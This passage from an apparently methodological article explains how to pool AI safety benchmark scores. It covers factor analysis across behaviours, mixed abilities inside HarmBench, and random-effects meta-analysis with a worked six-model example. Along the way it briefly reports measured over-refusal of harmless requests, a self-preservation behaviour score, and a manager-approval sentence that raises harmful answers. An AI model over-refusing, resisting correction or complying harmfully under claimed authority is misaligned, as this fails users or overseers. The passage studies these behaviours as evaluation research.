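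Beauducel and Kock use the inverse of the correlation matrix to find weights that make every indicator correlate equally with the total. For the three benchmarks above, their method gives about half the weight to OR-Bench-Hard, 48% to one of the harmful-request benchmarks and 2% to the other. The two harmful-request benchmarks are near-duplicates, but they get very different weights because their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard differ slightly. Another set of models could easily reverse those two weights.

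Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, give less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions resemble those of many others. When they added exact copies of benchmarks to a large collection, mostly of capability tests, models moved in the ranking by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 under their rule. But for safety tests, descriptions are a poor guide to what a benchmark measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and found that benchmarks described as measuring the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently.

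### Why some studies find a single factor

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that models which score well on one behaviour tend to score well on others. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty under pressure and acceptance of correction. Many scenarios ran over several turns, with a simulated user who pushed harder if the model began to give way. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses from 1 to 5. The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% were positive. The first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, explained 60.2% of the variance, against 7.8% for the second. Petrova and Burden compare this to the general factor in human intelligence research. Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading on the first component,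 and that loading was weak (−0.113).

The pattern is real, but the 60.2% adds little information beyond the correlations themselves. With 37 behaviours and a mean correlation of 0.54, the first component must explain at least (1 + 36 × 0.54)/37, or 55%, of the variance. It is unclear why the correlations are positive. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers may apply similar training to every objective. A developer with a large safety team would then do well on everything, even if the behaviours had nothing else in common. General capability could also explain the correlations. The factor correlates at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many capability benchmarks into one scale, although this is based on only 19 models. A single judge that favours a certain style of answer could also push all 37 scores in the same direction, though its scores agreed well with those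 of human raters.

Scenario design probably matters too. A response had to be both appropriate and helpful to get top marks, so a model couldn't score well by refusing everything. The suite also had no pair of tests that rewarded opposite behaviors, such as OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench.

Narrow suites also tend to produce one factor. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations, many of them the same model at different randomness settings, on harmful requests in ten languages. The first factor was 7.37 times as large as the second, and they concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism. On a second collection, the ratio was 3.31, just above their threshold of 3 for treating safety as one-dimensional. A suite with only harmful requests could hardly have revealed a trade-off between refusing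 those requests and answering harmless ones.

These studies are therefore compatible. Factor analysis describes how a particular set of models differs on a particular suite of tests, and it can't detect a behaviour that the suite leaves out. Finding a general factor in one suite doesn't justify averaging the scores from another.

### Mixtures inside a single benchmark

Even one benchmark can combine several properties. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests in the four HELM Safety benchmarks that might measure it. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, leaving too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had results for 81 models on 398 usable items.

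Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and tried to predict them from the rest. The best statistical model with a single ability score per AI model had a log-loss of 0.322, meaning it gave the true outcome a probability of about 72% on (geometric) average. Using separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text raised this to 77%. The first two scores correlate at 0.785, but the copyright score correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Their explanation is that reproducing a song lyric depends largely on whether the AI model memorised it. Without the copyright items, two scores still predicted better than one in every trial, but only by about one percentage point, so most of the practical problem comes from the copyright items.

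Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had similar overall refusal ability. On 13 items, one developer's models passed more often than the other's. When they matched models on the three separate abilities instead, this happened on only one item. The drop fits the idea that the single score had mixed different behaviours. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and matching on narrower abilities can hide real differences between developers.

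Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) uses a form of item response theory that estimates several abilities for each model. It covers 100 open-weight models and 16 benchmarks, ten of them from a safety suite. The analysis recovered two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning, without using labels for which benchmarks were which. HarmBench and most jailbreak tests followed the safety dimension, but HarmBench's copyright items again showed a different pattern. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and at almost zero with safety. Its questions require keeping track of who did what, so a model that reasons poorly can look biased. WMDP, which gives higher scores to models that lack dangerous knowledge, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning, so a less capable model can look safer.

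Desai and colleagues independently found that BBQ accuracy correlates more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Since this result holds in two different sets of models, there is a good case for leaving BBQ accuracy out of safety averages. The broader finding of two dimensions is less certain, because all of the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could reveal different dimensions.

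### Checks before averaging over benchmarks

An analyst should first drop benchmarks that nearly every model passes, at least when comparing models, and then check the sign of each correlation between the remaining benchmarks. Benchmarks that correlate negatively should get separate scores. The analyst should also compare each benchmark with a measure of general capability, which would reveal cases like BBQ and WMDP.

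Desai and colleagues offer a direct test for the remaining pairs. They combine the responses to two benchmarks, hide 20% of them, and predict the hidden responses twice, once with a single ability for each model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. If the single ability predicts about as well, the two benchmarks can plausibly share a score. This evidence is stronger when the benchmarks differ in format, because Desai and colleagues found cases where benchmarks with the same scoring format correlated more strongly than benchmarks about the same concept.

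Correlations between safety tests need error bars. Desai and colleagues compute theirs by resampling whole model families, since related models tend to score alike. Correlations based on few models are especially unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between two agent-safety measures went from −0.64 across seven models to +0.02 across 18.

A high correlation doesn't prove that two tests are interchangeable. In the OECD handbook's example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website correlated at 0.88 across countries, but they measure different things. Similarly, two benchmarks may rank models identically even if a new system prompt changes their failure rates differently. An analyst who wants to pool changes in failure rates should therefore check that the changes agree across benchmarks, not only the rates.

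If the benchmarks fail these checks, the analyst can still pool results across models by estimating a separate mean for each behaviour. If a single number is needed, the analyst should publish the weights and the rankings that other reasonable weights would give. Where a good score on one behaviour can't make up for a bad score on another, as when a truthful model helps someone with a weapon, a minimum standard for each behaviour is better than any weighted average.

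## Computing the pooled mean

Once an analyst has an effect estimate and a standard error for every model on one behaviour, the next step is to average them. Random-effects analysis rests on a formula with two levels:

true effect of a model = pooled mean + the model's deviation

observed effect of a model = its true effect + sampling error

The deviations have variance τ² (tau-squared), the between-model variance. The sampling error has variance v, the square of the model's standard error. If the deviations and sampling errors are independent, each model's observed effect varies around the pooled mean with variance v + τ². Common-effect analysis uses the same formula but sets τ² to zero.

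Both analyses compute the pooled mean as Σwy/Σw, where y is each observed effect and w is its weight. The weight is the inverse of the variance, 1/v in common-effect analysis and 1/(v + τ²) in random-effects analysis. Inverse-variance weights make the pooled mean as precise as possible, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviewers. The standard error of the pooled mean is √(1/Σw) if the models' sampling errors are unrelated, which is not quite true when the models all answer the same prompts.

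### Six models, worked through

Suppose testers take the sentence about a manager's approval from the earlier example and add it to requests sent to six models. The rate of harmful answers rises by 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 20 percentage points. The standard error is 2 points for each of the first five models and 1 point for the sixth, because the testers gave the sixth model four times as many prompts.

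In a common-effect analysis, the first five models each get a weight of 1/4 and the sixth gets a weight of 1, for a total of 2.25. The weighted sum of the effects is 0.25 × 30 + 20 = 27.5, so the mean is 27.5/2.25 = 12.2 points. Its standard error is √(1/2.25) = 0.67, and the 95% interval runs from 10.9 to 13.5. None of the six models had an observed effect in that range.

Cochran's Q tests whether chance could explain such a spread. It is the sum of each model's squared distance from the common-effect mean, divided by v. The first five models contribute 26.1, 16.9, 9.7, 4.5 and 1.2, and the sixth contributes 60.5, for a total of 118.9. If all six models had the same true effect, Q would average 5, the number of models minus one (its degrees of freedom), and would exceed 11.1 only one time in twenty.

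This test is a poor way to choose between the two analyses, though many analysts use it for that. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, point out that identical effects are seldom plausible and that the test often misses real differences. A small Q from six models is therefore weak evidence that they are alike.

Q is more useful for estimating τ². The statisticians Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird proposed the best-known method in 1986. On average, Q equals its degrees of freedom plus τ² × C, where C = Σw − Σw²/Σw and each w is a common-effect weight. The method sets this average equal to the observed Q and solves for τ². In the example, C is 2.25 − 1.3125/2.25 = 1.667, so τ² = (118.9 − 5)/1.667 = 68.3. When the result is negative, the analyst replaces it with zero.

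The random-effects weights are then 1/(4 + 68.3) = 0.0138 for each of the first five models and 1/(1 + 68.3) = 0.0144 for the sixth. The mean falls to 8.4 points and its standard error rises to 3.5.

### Why the precise outlier loses its grip

The sixth model's weight falls from 44% in the common-effect analysis to 17.3% in the random-effects analysis, where each of the others has 16.5%. Its extra prompts cut its variance from 4 to 1 in the first analysis, but only from 72.3 to 69.3 in the second. The extra prompts make the estimate for the sixth model more precise, but it is still only one model from the distribution whose mean the analyst wants to estimate. With τ² held at 68.3, even an unlimited number of prompts would raise its weight only to 17.5%.

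The two means differ so much because the most precise estimate is also the largest. If the testers had given the extra prompts to the model with an effect of 8 points, both means would have been between 8 and 8.5.

The outlier still has a lot of influence, as any value far from the rest would. Without it, the pooled mean is 6.0 and τ² is 6. Analysts should therefore repeat the calculation with each model left out in turn. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* includes this check for its 20 sets of brain recordings, but a separate check mattered more there. Two pooled effects were statistically significant, and neither remained so after datasets that had raised warnings during fitting were excluded.

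### Better estimates of tau-squared

The DerSimonian-Laird figure of 68.3 looks too high. The ordinary sample variance of the six effects is only 40.7, and part of that is sampling error. The simple variance method subtracts the average sampling variance of 3.5, which gives 37.2.

The DerSimonian-Laird figure is higher because Q gives more weight to precisely measured models, and here the most precisely measured model is the outlier. If all six models had a standard error of 2, both methods would give 36.7. If the model with an effect of 8 had received the extra prompts, DerSimonian-Laird would give 27.5 and the simple method would still give 37.2. The same six effects can produce very different DerSimonian-Laird estimates, depending on which model received the most prompts. Critics more often complain that the method underestimates τ². Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods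 to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, warn that this can happen, especially when τ² is large, and make the interval for the mean too narrow.

Many statisticians now prefer restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. Ordinary maximum likelihood looks for the mean and τ² that would make the observed effects most probable, assuming that the true effects follow a bell curve. In the example it gives a τ² of 33.4. This tends to be too low, because the method measures the spread around a mean that it has fitted to the same data. REML corrects for this, much as dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects an ordinary sample variance. *Evaluation of statistical methods used to meta‐analyse results from interrupted time series*, a simulation study of medical data, gives the REML formula as:

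τ² = Σw²[(y − mean)² − v]/Σw² + 1/Σw

The random-effects weights used here and the mean both depend on τ², so a computer has to start with a guess and apply the formula repeatedly. Starting from 37.2, the estimate goes to 39.9, then 40.1, and settles at 40.2. Occasionally the procedure does not converge.

Researchers have compared these methods mostly by simulation. Veroniki and colleagues reviewed 16 estimators and favoured REML for continuous outcomes and the Paule-Mandel method more generally. Paule-Mandel finds the τ² at which Q, recalculated with random-effects weights, equals its degrees of freedom. Here it gives 38.7. Langan et al. (2018) found that Paule-Mandel overestimates τ² considerably when studies differ greatly in size, and they recommend REML. Cochrane, the organisation behind the medical handbook, has made REML the default in its review software, and REML is a sensible default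 for AI models too.

No estimator works well with very few models, however. Langan et al. advise against relying on the estimate to measure how much studies differ when there are only a few. Noisy measurements also make the estimate less accurate. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small neural networks to do random-effects meta-analysis on simulated studies, and calculated the largest share of the variation in the true τ² that could be predicted from the data. This was 76% when most of the variance came from real differences between studies, and 40% when most of it came from sampling error.

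### An interval for a handful of models

The conventional 95% interval for the pooled mean is calculated as if the estimate of τ² were exact, so it is too narrow when there are few models. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, simulated meta-analyses in which the true average effect was zero, so 5% should have been significant. With two studies whose true effects differed, the conventional method with DerSimonian-Laird could give a significant result over 30% of the time. With five studies of equal size, the rate was between 5.7% and 12.7%.

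The Hartung-Knapp method keeps the pooled mean but changes the interval in two ways. It calculates the variance of the mean from how far the observed effects actually lie from it:

variance of the mean = Σw(y − mean)² / [(k − 1)Σw]

Here k is the number of models. The method also replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve. The multiplier is 2.57 for six models and 4.30 for three. In the simulations with five equal-sized studies, the error rate was between 4.7% and 5.5%.

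This is how the methods compare on the six models:

| Method for τ² | τ² | Pooled mean | Conventional standard error | Conventional 95% interval | Hartung-Knapp 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian-Laird | 68.3 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 15.2 | 1.7 to 15.2 |
| Simple variance | 37.2 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 to 13.6 | 1.7 to 15.3 |
| REML | 40.2 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 to 13.8 | 1.7 to 15.3 |

The pooled mean barely changes with the estimate of τ², but the conventional interval changes considerably. The Hartung-Knapp interval is almost the same in every row, which is a strong practical reason to use it when τ² is uncertain. Langan et al. found the same robustness in simulations.

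The choice of interval can decide whether a finding is significant. IntHout and colleagues reanalysed five trials of zinc as a treatment for colds. The pooled reduction in symptoms was 0.39 standard deviations, and the conventional interval ran from a reduction of 0.77 to a reduction of 0.02. The Hartung-Knapp interval ran from a reduction of 1.02 to an increase of 0.24. Of 689 medical meta-analyses, 315 were significant by the conventional method, and a quarter of those were not significant by Hartung-Knapp. This doesn't prove those findings were false, since nobody knows which of the treatments worked.

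One flaw of the Hartung-Knapp correction is that it can reduce the standard error, even though it is meant to add caution. This happens in the first row of the table, where DerSimonian-Laird set τ² so high that the observed effects lie closer to the mean than the weights imply. Hartung-Knapp therefore multiplies the variance of the mean by 0.58, and the standard error falls from 3.5 to 2.6. The table partly hides this because Hartung-Knapp also uses a larger multiplier to convert the standard error into an interval. Without it, the interval would be much narrower than the conventional one.

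Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a modified version designed to prevent this by never letting the multiplying factor fall below 1. With the DerSimonian-Laird τ², the modified interval is −0.5 to 17.3, which includes zero. With REML it is 1.5 to 15.4, almost the same as the unmodified interval. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI systems that judge written text, uses REML with the modified interval to pool each model's results over three tasks.

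Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, accept the Hartung-Knapp method as a possible replacement for the standard one but recommend reporting conventional results alongside it, which is good advice for AI evaluations. With few models, REML and a Hartung-Knapp interval make a reasonable main analysis, and the modified version is a useful check. One much larger study can still raise the Hartung-Knapp error rate to about 10%, so testers who want a trustworthy average should give every model a similar number of prompts.

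### A sample of what?

The formula treats true effects as random draws from a distribution, but nobody chose the models at random. Manski (2026) makes the same objection to medical meta-analysis in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, noting that DerSimonian and Laird imagined "a population of potential studies" without explaining what it was or why the actual studies were a random sample from it. They also didn't explain how an average over studies relates to the average over a population of patients, which is what a doctor needs to know.

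The objection applies at least as strongly to AI models. A company deciding whether to deploy a model wants to know how that model will behave with the company's users, and has no obvious reason to care about the average over all the models that somebody might have tested. The two parts of the objection need separate answers, because justifying the distribution doesn't necessarily give anyone a reason to care about its mean.

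In answer to the first part, Higgins and colleagues agree that studies are not random draws, since researchers design each new study in light of earlier ones, but they say that exchangeability is enough. Exchangeability means that swapping the models' labels would not change the analyst's expectations about their effects. Under broad conditions, this implies that the analyst can treat the effects as independent draws from a common distribution whose details are unknown.

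This is a good answer, but it makes the justification depend on what the analyst knows. If the analyst knew beforehand that the sixth model was the only one without safety training, the six would not be exchangeable, just as models with and without a filter are not. The analysis should then account for safety training and treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable, or report 6 points for the five trained models and 20 for the sixth. An analyst who thinks of this explanation only after seeing the 20 has a weaker case, because almost any outlier has some unusual feature.

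Contrasts meet the condition more easily than failure rates do. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, written for medical researchers, explains that meta-analysts ordinarily assume that differences between two treatments are exchangeable across studies. They don't assume this of each treatment's absolute results, which depend on the patients and the investigators' skill. Similarly, a tester may know that one model refuses far more often than another and still have no idea which of them the manager's sentence will affect more.

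To apply the pooled mean to a model outside the roster, the analyst must also judge that the new model is exchangeable with the tested ones. For example, a successor model would not be exchangeable if its developer had trained it on this test.

Exchangeability doesn't answer the second part of the objection, because the analyst still has to say what the mean is for. In *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018) concede that if exchangeability is the only justification for the distribution, there is no direct reason to estimate the mean "beyond computational convenience".

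### Describing the roster instead

Another option is to describe only the models in the study and make no claims about the wider population. *Statistical Models for Meta-Analysis* calls this the fixed-effects model, with "effects" in the plural because the true effects may all differ. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* similarly presents its pooled results only as a summary of its own three tasks.

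The obvious summary of the six models is their plain average, 8.3 points. Its standard error comes only from sampling error and is √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1)/6 = 0.76, so the 95% interval is 6.8 to 9.8. The random-effects mean was almost the same, but its standard error was between 2.6 and 3.5. It is less precise because it estimates the average for the wider population of models, while the plain average describes only these six. Testing with more prompts could make the plain average's standard error as small as desired, but the standard error of the random-effects mean would stay above 2.5 until the testers added more models.

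The random-sample objection doesn't apply to this reply, which is only about the models tested. Readers may still generalise the result to other models. A report that gives 6.8 to 9.8 as the effect "on language models" makes this mistake, because the interval is too narrow for a claim about language models in general.

Rice and colleagues defend a less obvious choice, which is to use the common-effect result itself as the description. They show that inverse-variance weighting gives a valid estimate and standard error for a weighted average of the true effects, even when those effects are unequal. On this reading, 12.2 with a standard error of 0.67 is a valid estimate of an average that gives the sixth model 44% of the weight. Whether to use the method should therefore depend on whether that average is of interest, not on a test of whether the effects are equal. Deeks and colleagues also acknowledge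 this interpretation.

In medicine, such an average can be meaningful. The weights reflect how many people each study contributed and how much information each person provided, so the average describes the population formed by merging the studies. Rice and colleagues use the example of a genetic variant and blood pressure in six groups of people, mostly similar in ancestry, where it is reasonable to ask about the merged population. It may not be reasonable in their example of magnesium after a heart attack, where the trials include several small ones and one with 58,050 patients, which would dominate the average.

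With AI models, the weights mostly reflect how much each model was tested. The sixth model has 44% of the weight because it received more prompts, not because more people use it. If the testers gave it another ten thousand prompts, the quantity they were estimating would move towards 20. In *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects*, Stevens objects to the method in general because the variances of the available studies define its target after the fact. The objection seems decisive for most averages over models. An analyst who wants to describe a particular set of models should choose the weights openly, whether equal or based on use. If the sixth model accounted for 2% of use and the others shared the rest equally, the use-weighted average would be 6.3.

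The common-effect calculation is still useful for testing whether the manager's sentence has any effect on any model. If it has none, the weighted average of the true effects is zero whatever the weights. Rice and colleagues show that the total evidence against "no effect anywhere", the sum of (y/standard error)², splits into a part for the average effect and a part for the differences between models. The second part is Cochran's Q. In the example, 455 = 336 + 119. Checking both parts matters when effects in opposite directions could cancel in the average, as with the error rates of Ma and colleagues' software agents.

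Some statisticians dislike the whole fixed-effects approach. *What am I missing and what will this paper likely lead researchers* (2017), a critical response to Rice and colleagues, argues that the approach appeals to people because they want to avoid stating prior beliefs about how much effects vary. This criticism is strong when the goal is to predict a new model's effect, which requires some assumption about that variation, but weak when the goal is only to summarise six known models.

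Manski proposes working out what each study implies about the population of interest, instead of averaging over studies. If one study implies a survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7, another between 0.2 and 0.6, and a third between 0.5 and 1, only rates from 0.5 to 0.6 fit all three. To apply this to AI, an analyst would have to assume how far a new model can differ from the tested ones. Suppose the new model's effect must lie within 10 points of each of the six tested models' effects. Ignoring sampling error, the model with an effect of 2 then implies a value of at most 12, and the model with an effect of 20 implies at least 10, which leaves a range of 10 to 12. With a limit of 8 points, no value would fit. The range of 10 to 12 is narrow only because the assumption comes close to contradicting the data. A limit of 15 points, which is easier to believe, would widen it to 5 to 17.

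## Measuring how much models differ

The six models' effects range from 2 to 20 percentage points, with a pooled mean of about 8.4. The confidence interval around the mean is a poor guide to that spread, because it measures only how precisely the mean is estimated. With six hundred models as varied as these six, the interval would shrink to about 7.7 to 9.1, but the models would differ just as much. Deeks and colleagues warn that readers often mistake this interval for a measure of how much the effects vary.

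The most direct measure is τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across models, in the same units as the effects. The DerSimonian-Laird estimate of the between-model variance, τ², was 68.3, so τ is 8.3 points. Analysts more often report I-squared or the prediction interval, both derived from τ².

### I-squared and the prediction interval

I-squared (I²) is the share of the observed variation between models that is real difference and not sampling noise:

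I² = τ² / (τ² + typical sampling variance)

Five of the six models have a sampling variance of 4, and the sixth has 1. The usual formula for the typical sampling variance gives 3.0, so I² is 68.3/(68.3 + 3.0), or 95.8%. With the DerSimonian-Laird estimate, a shortcut is to subtract the degrees of freedom from Cochran's Q and divide the result by Q, which gives (118.9 − 5)/118.9, also 95.8%.

Nearly all of the observed spread is therefore real. But I² has no units, so it doesn't show how wide the spread is. If every effect and standard error in the example were ten times smaller, I² would still be 95.8%, although the effects would range only from 0.2 to 2 points. Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *Basics of meta-analysis*, give the example of a treatment with a mean effect of 50 points and an I² of 50%. Its effects in different populations might range from 40 to 60 or from 10 to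 90, and I² doesn't show which. They recommend reporting the range.

The prediction interval is such a range. It covers the values in which the true effect of a new, comparable model is expected to fall:

prediction interval = pooled mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the pooled mean, and t is a multiplier from the t-distribution. A common choice is k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of models, which gives t = 2.78 for six models. With the DerSimonian-Laird figures, the interval is 8.4 ± 2.78 × √(68.3 + 12.0), or about −16 to 33 points. Deeks and colleagues now use k − 1 degrees of freedom, which narrows the interval to about −15 to 31 points.

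### Why the interval extends below zero

All six observed effects are positive, yet the interval allows for a model in which the manager's sentence cuts harmful answers by 16 points. The interval is this wide partly because there are so few models. If the analyst knew the mean and τ exactly, it would extend 1.96τ on either side of the mean, from −8 to 25.

Most of the rest comes from assuming that true effects follow a bell curve. The curve is symmetrical, so the sixth model, which lies 11.6 points above the mean, stretches the distribution downwards as much as upwards, even though no model in the data had an effect below 2. A bell curve would be the wrong choice for an analyst with good reason to think that a claim of approval never makes a model more careful, but a model trained to distrust claims of authority might well refuse more often when given one.

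The table shows how much the interval depends on the outlier and on the method used to estimate τ². The second row treats the mean and τ as known, and every row from the third on uses k − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Calculation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| DerSimonian-Laird, k − 2 degrees of freedom | −16 to 33 |
| DerSimonian-Laird, mean and τ treated as known | −8 to 25 |
| DerSimonian-Laird, k − 1 degrees of freedom | −15 to 31 |
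| REML | −9 to 26 |
| DerSimonian-Laird, without the sixth model | −2 to 14 |

Deeks and colleagues caution that prediction intervals from few studies can be spuriously wide or narrow, and encourage them only with about five studies or more. They also think the interval is more useful for summarising the spread among the studies already analysed than for forecasting. The interval of −16 to 33 doesn't summarise the spread among the six models very well, since none of them has an effect near either end.

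Six models are too few to estimate τ² precisely. The Q-profile method gives a confidence interval for τ² by recalculating Q with random-effects weights for many possible values of τ² and keeping those for which Q is neither surprisingly large nor surprisingly small. For six models, Q must fall between 0.83 and 12.83, which allows any τ² from about 14 to 243. This interval is much wider than the gap between the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of 68.3 and the REML estimate of 40.2. At the lower end of the interval, 95% of models would have effects between about 1 and 16 points, so the sentence would almost always do harm. At the upper end, the 95% range would be −22 to 39 points.

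The same calculation puts I² between 82% and 99%, which is less precise than it sounds because it covers a fourfold range of τ. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* notes that most medical meta-analyses are small too, with medians of three to seven studies across surveys of Cochrane reviews, so it is often hard to tell how much their effects vary.

### Why large test sets push I-squared towards 100%

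More prompts reduce the sampling variance but don't change τ², so I² rises towards 100% as the test set grows. Nakao and Takemoto gave each model 270 prompts. The sampling variance is then largest at a failure rate of 50%, where it is 9.3 squared points. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 27.8 points, I² at that sampling variance is 773/(773 + 9.3), or about 99%.

A spread of 27.8 points is large and should matter to anyone choosing a model. But an I² of 99% can also come from a spread a tenth as large. With 27,000 prompts per model and a standard deviation of 2.78 points, I² is exactly the same, although nearly all the models would have failure rates between 44% and 56%. The table gives I² for other combinations of prompt count and standard deviation, again for failure rates near 50%.

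| Standard deviation of true rates | 20 prompts per model | 270 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 7% | 49% | 95% |
| 10 points | 44% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 27.8 points | 86% | 99% | 99.9% |

An evaluator would report the same 3-point spread among models as trivial inconsistency after a small test and extreme inconsistency after a large one.

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed that I² rises as trials become more precise, using 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. They kept the estimated τ² from those trials and simulated new results as if each trial had been 4, 16 or 64 times as precise. I² was 18.6% in the original data and 29.2%, 84.8% and 96.0% in the three simulations, while the estimates of τ² showed no trend. In a separate collection of 157 real meta-analyses, they excluded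 those with no estimated heterogeneity and found that I² still rose with study size after adjusting for τ.

The problem is worse for absolute rates than for contrasts such as odds ratios. Pooling failure rates is much like pooling prevalence, the share of people with a condition. Migliavaca, Stein and colleagues (2022) found that meta-analyses of prevalence often have a high I² even when the real differences are modest. The median I² across 134 such analyses was 96.9%, while for odds ratios from medical trials it is about 22%.

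The usual labels for I² are unreliable for AI evaluations. Deeks and colleagues offer a rough guide for randomised trials, in which 30% to 60% may be moderate heterogeneity, 50% to 90% substantial and 75% to 100% considerable. They made the ranges overlap on purpose and advise reviewers to avoid simple thresholds. A model evaluation with thousands of prompts will fall in the top range almost automatically.

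Using I² as a target also causes problems. Rücker and colleagues mention a proposal to remove outlying trials one at a time until I² falls below a chosen level. In reply, Higgins showed that the most efficient way to lower I² can be to remove a large trial close to the pooled estimate, even though that trial is not an outlier. Rücker and colleagues propose instead that analysts decide in advance how much real variation matters. For example, a reviewer might decide that odds ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.25 are too different to pool, which corresponds to a τ of 0.22 on the log scale. Evaluators of AI models could set a similar threshold in percentage points. I² is still worth reporting as a check on whether the spread is mostly noise, but τ and the prediction interval are better guides to whether the spread is large enough to matter.

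### Forest plots, leave-one-out checks and hidden clusters

A forest plot shows each model's effect as a block with a horizontal line for its confidence interval. The block's area represents the model's weight, and a diamond at the bottom shows the pooled mean and its interval. In a plot of the six models, the sixth model's line would run from 18 to 22, while none of the others would extend past 13.9. Readers would see at once that one model accounts for most of the disagreement, which they couldn't tell from I² or the prediction interval. Sorting the models by effect and drawing the prediction interval under the diamond also help.

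A leave-one-out check measures each model's influence by repeating the analysis without it. Dropping any one of the first five models leaves a pooled mean between 8.1 and 9.7 and a τ² between 62 and 83. Dropping the sixth cuts τ² to 6 and I² to 60%. The conclusion that the sentence raises harmful answers on average still holds, but the estimate of how much models differ depends almost entirely on the sixth model. Deeks and colleagues advise against excluding studies on the basis of their results, so it is sensible to report the analysis both with and without the sixth model. The check can miss a pair of outliers. If a seventh model also had an effect of 20, removing either one would leave the other in the analysis.

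A random-effects meta-analysis can miss clusters of models. Suppose testers measure twenty models very precisely, and the manager's sentence has no effect on ten of them and raises harmful answers by 20 points in the other ten. The pooled mean is 10, although no model has an effect near 10. Leaving out one model moves the mean only to 9.5 or 10.5, so the result looks stable. The prediction interval runs from −12 to 32, and it assumes a bell curve in which effects near 10 are the most common. A plot of the twenty effects would show the two groups. The analyst could then look for a cause, such as a filter on half of the models, and report the groups separately if independent evidence supports that cause. With only six models, or with noisy estimates, apparent clusters can easily arise by chance.

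### The 126 coding agents

An average also hides effects that go in opposite directions, as with the error rates of the coding agents in Ma and colleagues' May 2026 study. That study measured whether the agent fixed the bug, which is task success rather than safety, but a safety measure that helped some models and harmed others would create the same statistical problem.

The 64,380 attempts came from public records of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python software, and the 126 configurations used 43 frameworks in total. For each configuration, Ma and colleagues calculated an effect for each of 13 measured features of an attempt, such as its length or its error rate. The effect is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt had a lower value than a randomly chosen failed attempt from the same configuration, minus the probability that it had a higher one. It ranges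 from −1 to 1, and a positive effect means that lower values went with success. Seven configurations had too few successes or too few failures to be included, which left 119.

Ma and colleagues supplement I² with direction counts, the numbers of configurations with positive and negative effects. Configurations with effects near zero are in neither count. These are six of the 13 features:

| Feature of an attempt | Pooled mean | Lower value went with success | Higher value went with success | I² |
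|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | +0.320 | 111 | 4 | 91.4% |
| Repeating earlier sequences of actions | +0.263 | 113 | 3 | 90.3% |
| Share of actions spent exploring code | +0.018 | 61 | 44 | 89.4% |
| Share of actions spent on tests | −0.036 | 29 | 55 | 75.7% |
| Share of turns with errors | +0.006 | 47 | 48 | 69.4% |
| Errors soon followed by more errors | +0.046 | 76 | 13 | 45.0% |

I² is almost the same for the number of turns and for exploration, yet nearly all configurations agree on the direction for the number of turns and are divided on exploration. The error rate has a lower I² than either, although its direction is the most evenly split. A researcher who used I² to decide which findings carry over to other agents would therefore trust the error rate more than the number of turns, even though the direction carries over for the number of turns and not for the error rate.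 Ma and colleagues call a feature "configuration-specific" when its I² is 75% or higher, but their counts of configurations in each direction are more useful.

Their label also depends on the amount of data. Running a test after changing the code, one of seven yes-or-no habits they tested, has an I² of exactly 75.0%. With half as many attempts per configuration, it would have been about 60%. The advice to test after every change came from earlier work on a single framework, but across 86 configurations with usable data, the habit was associated with success in 50 and with failure in 33.

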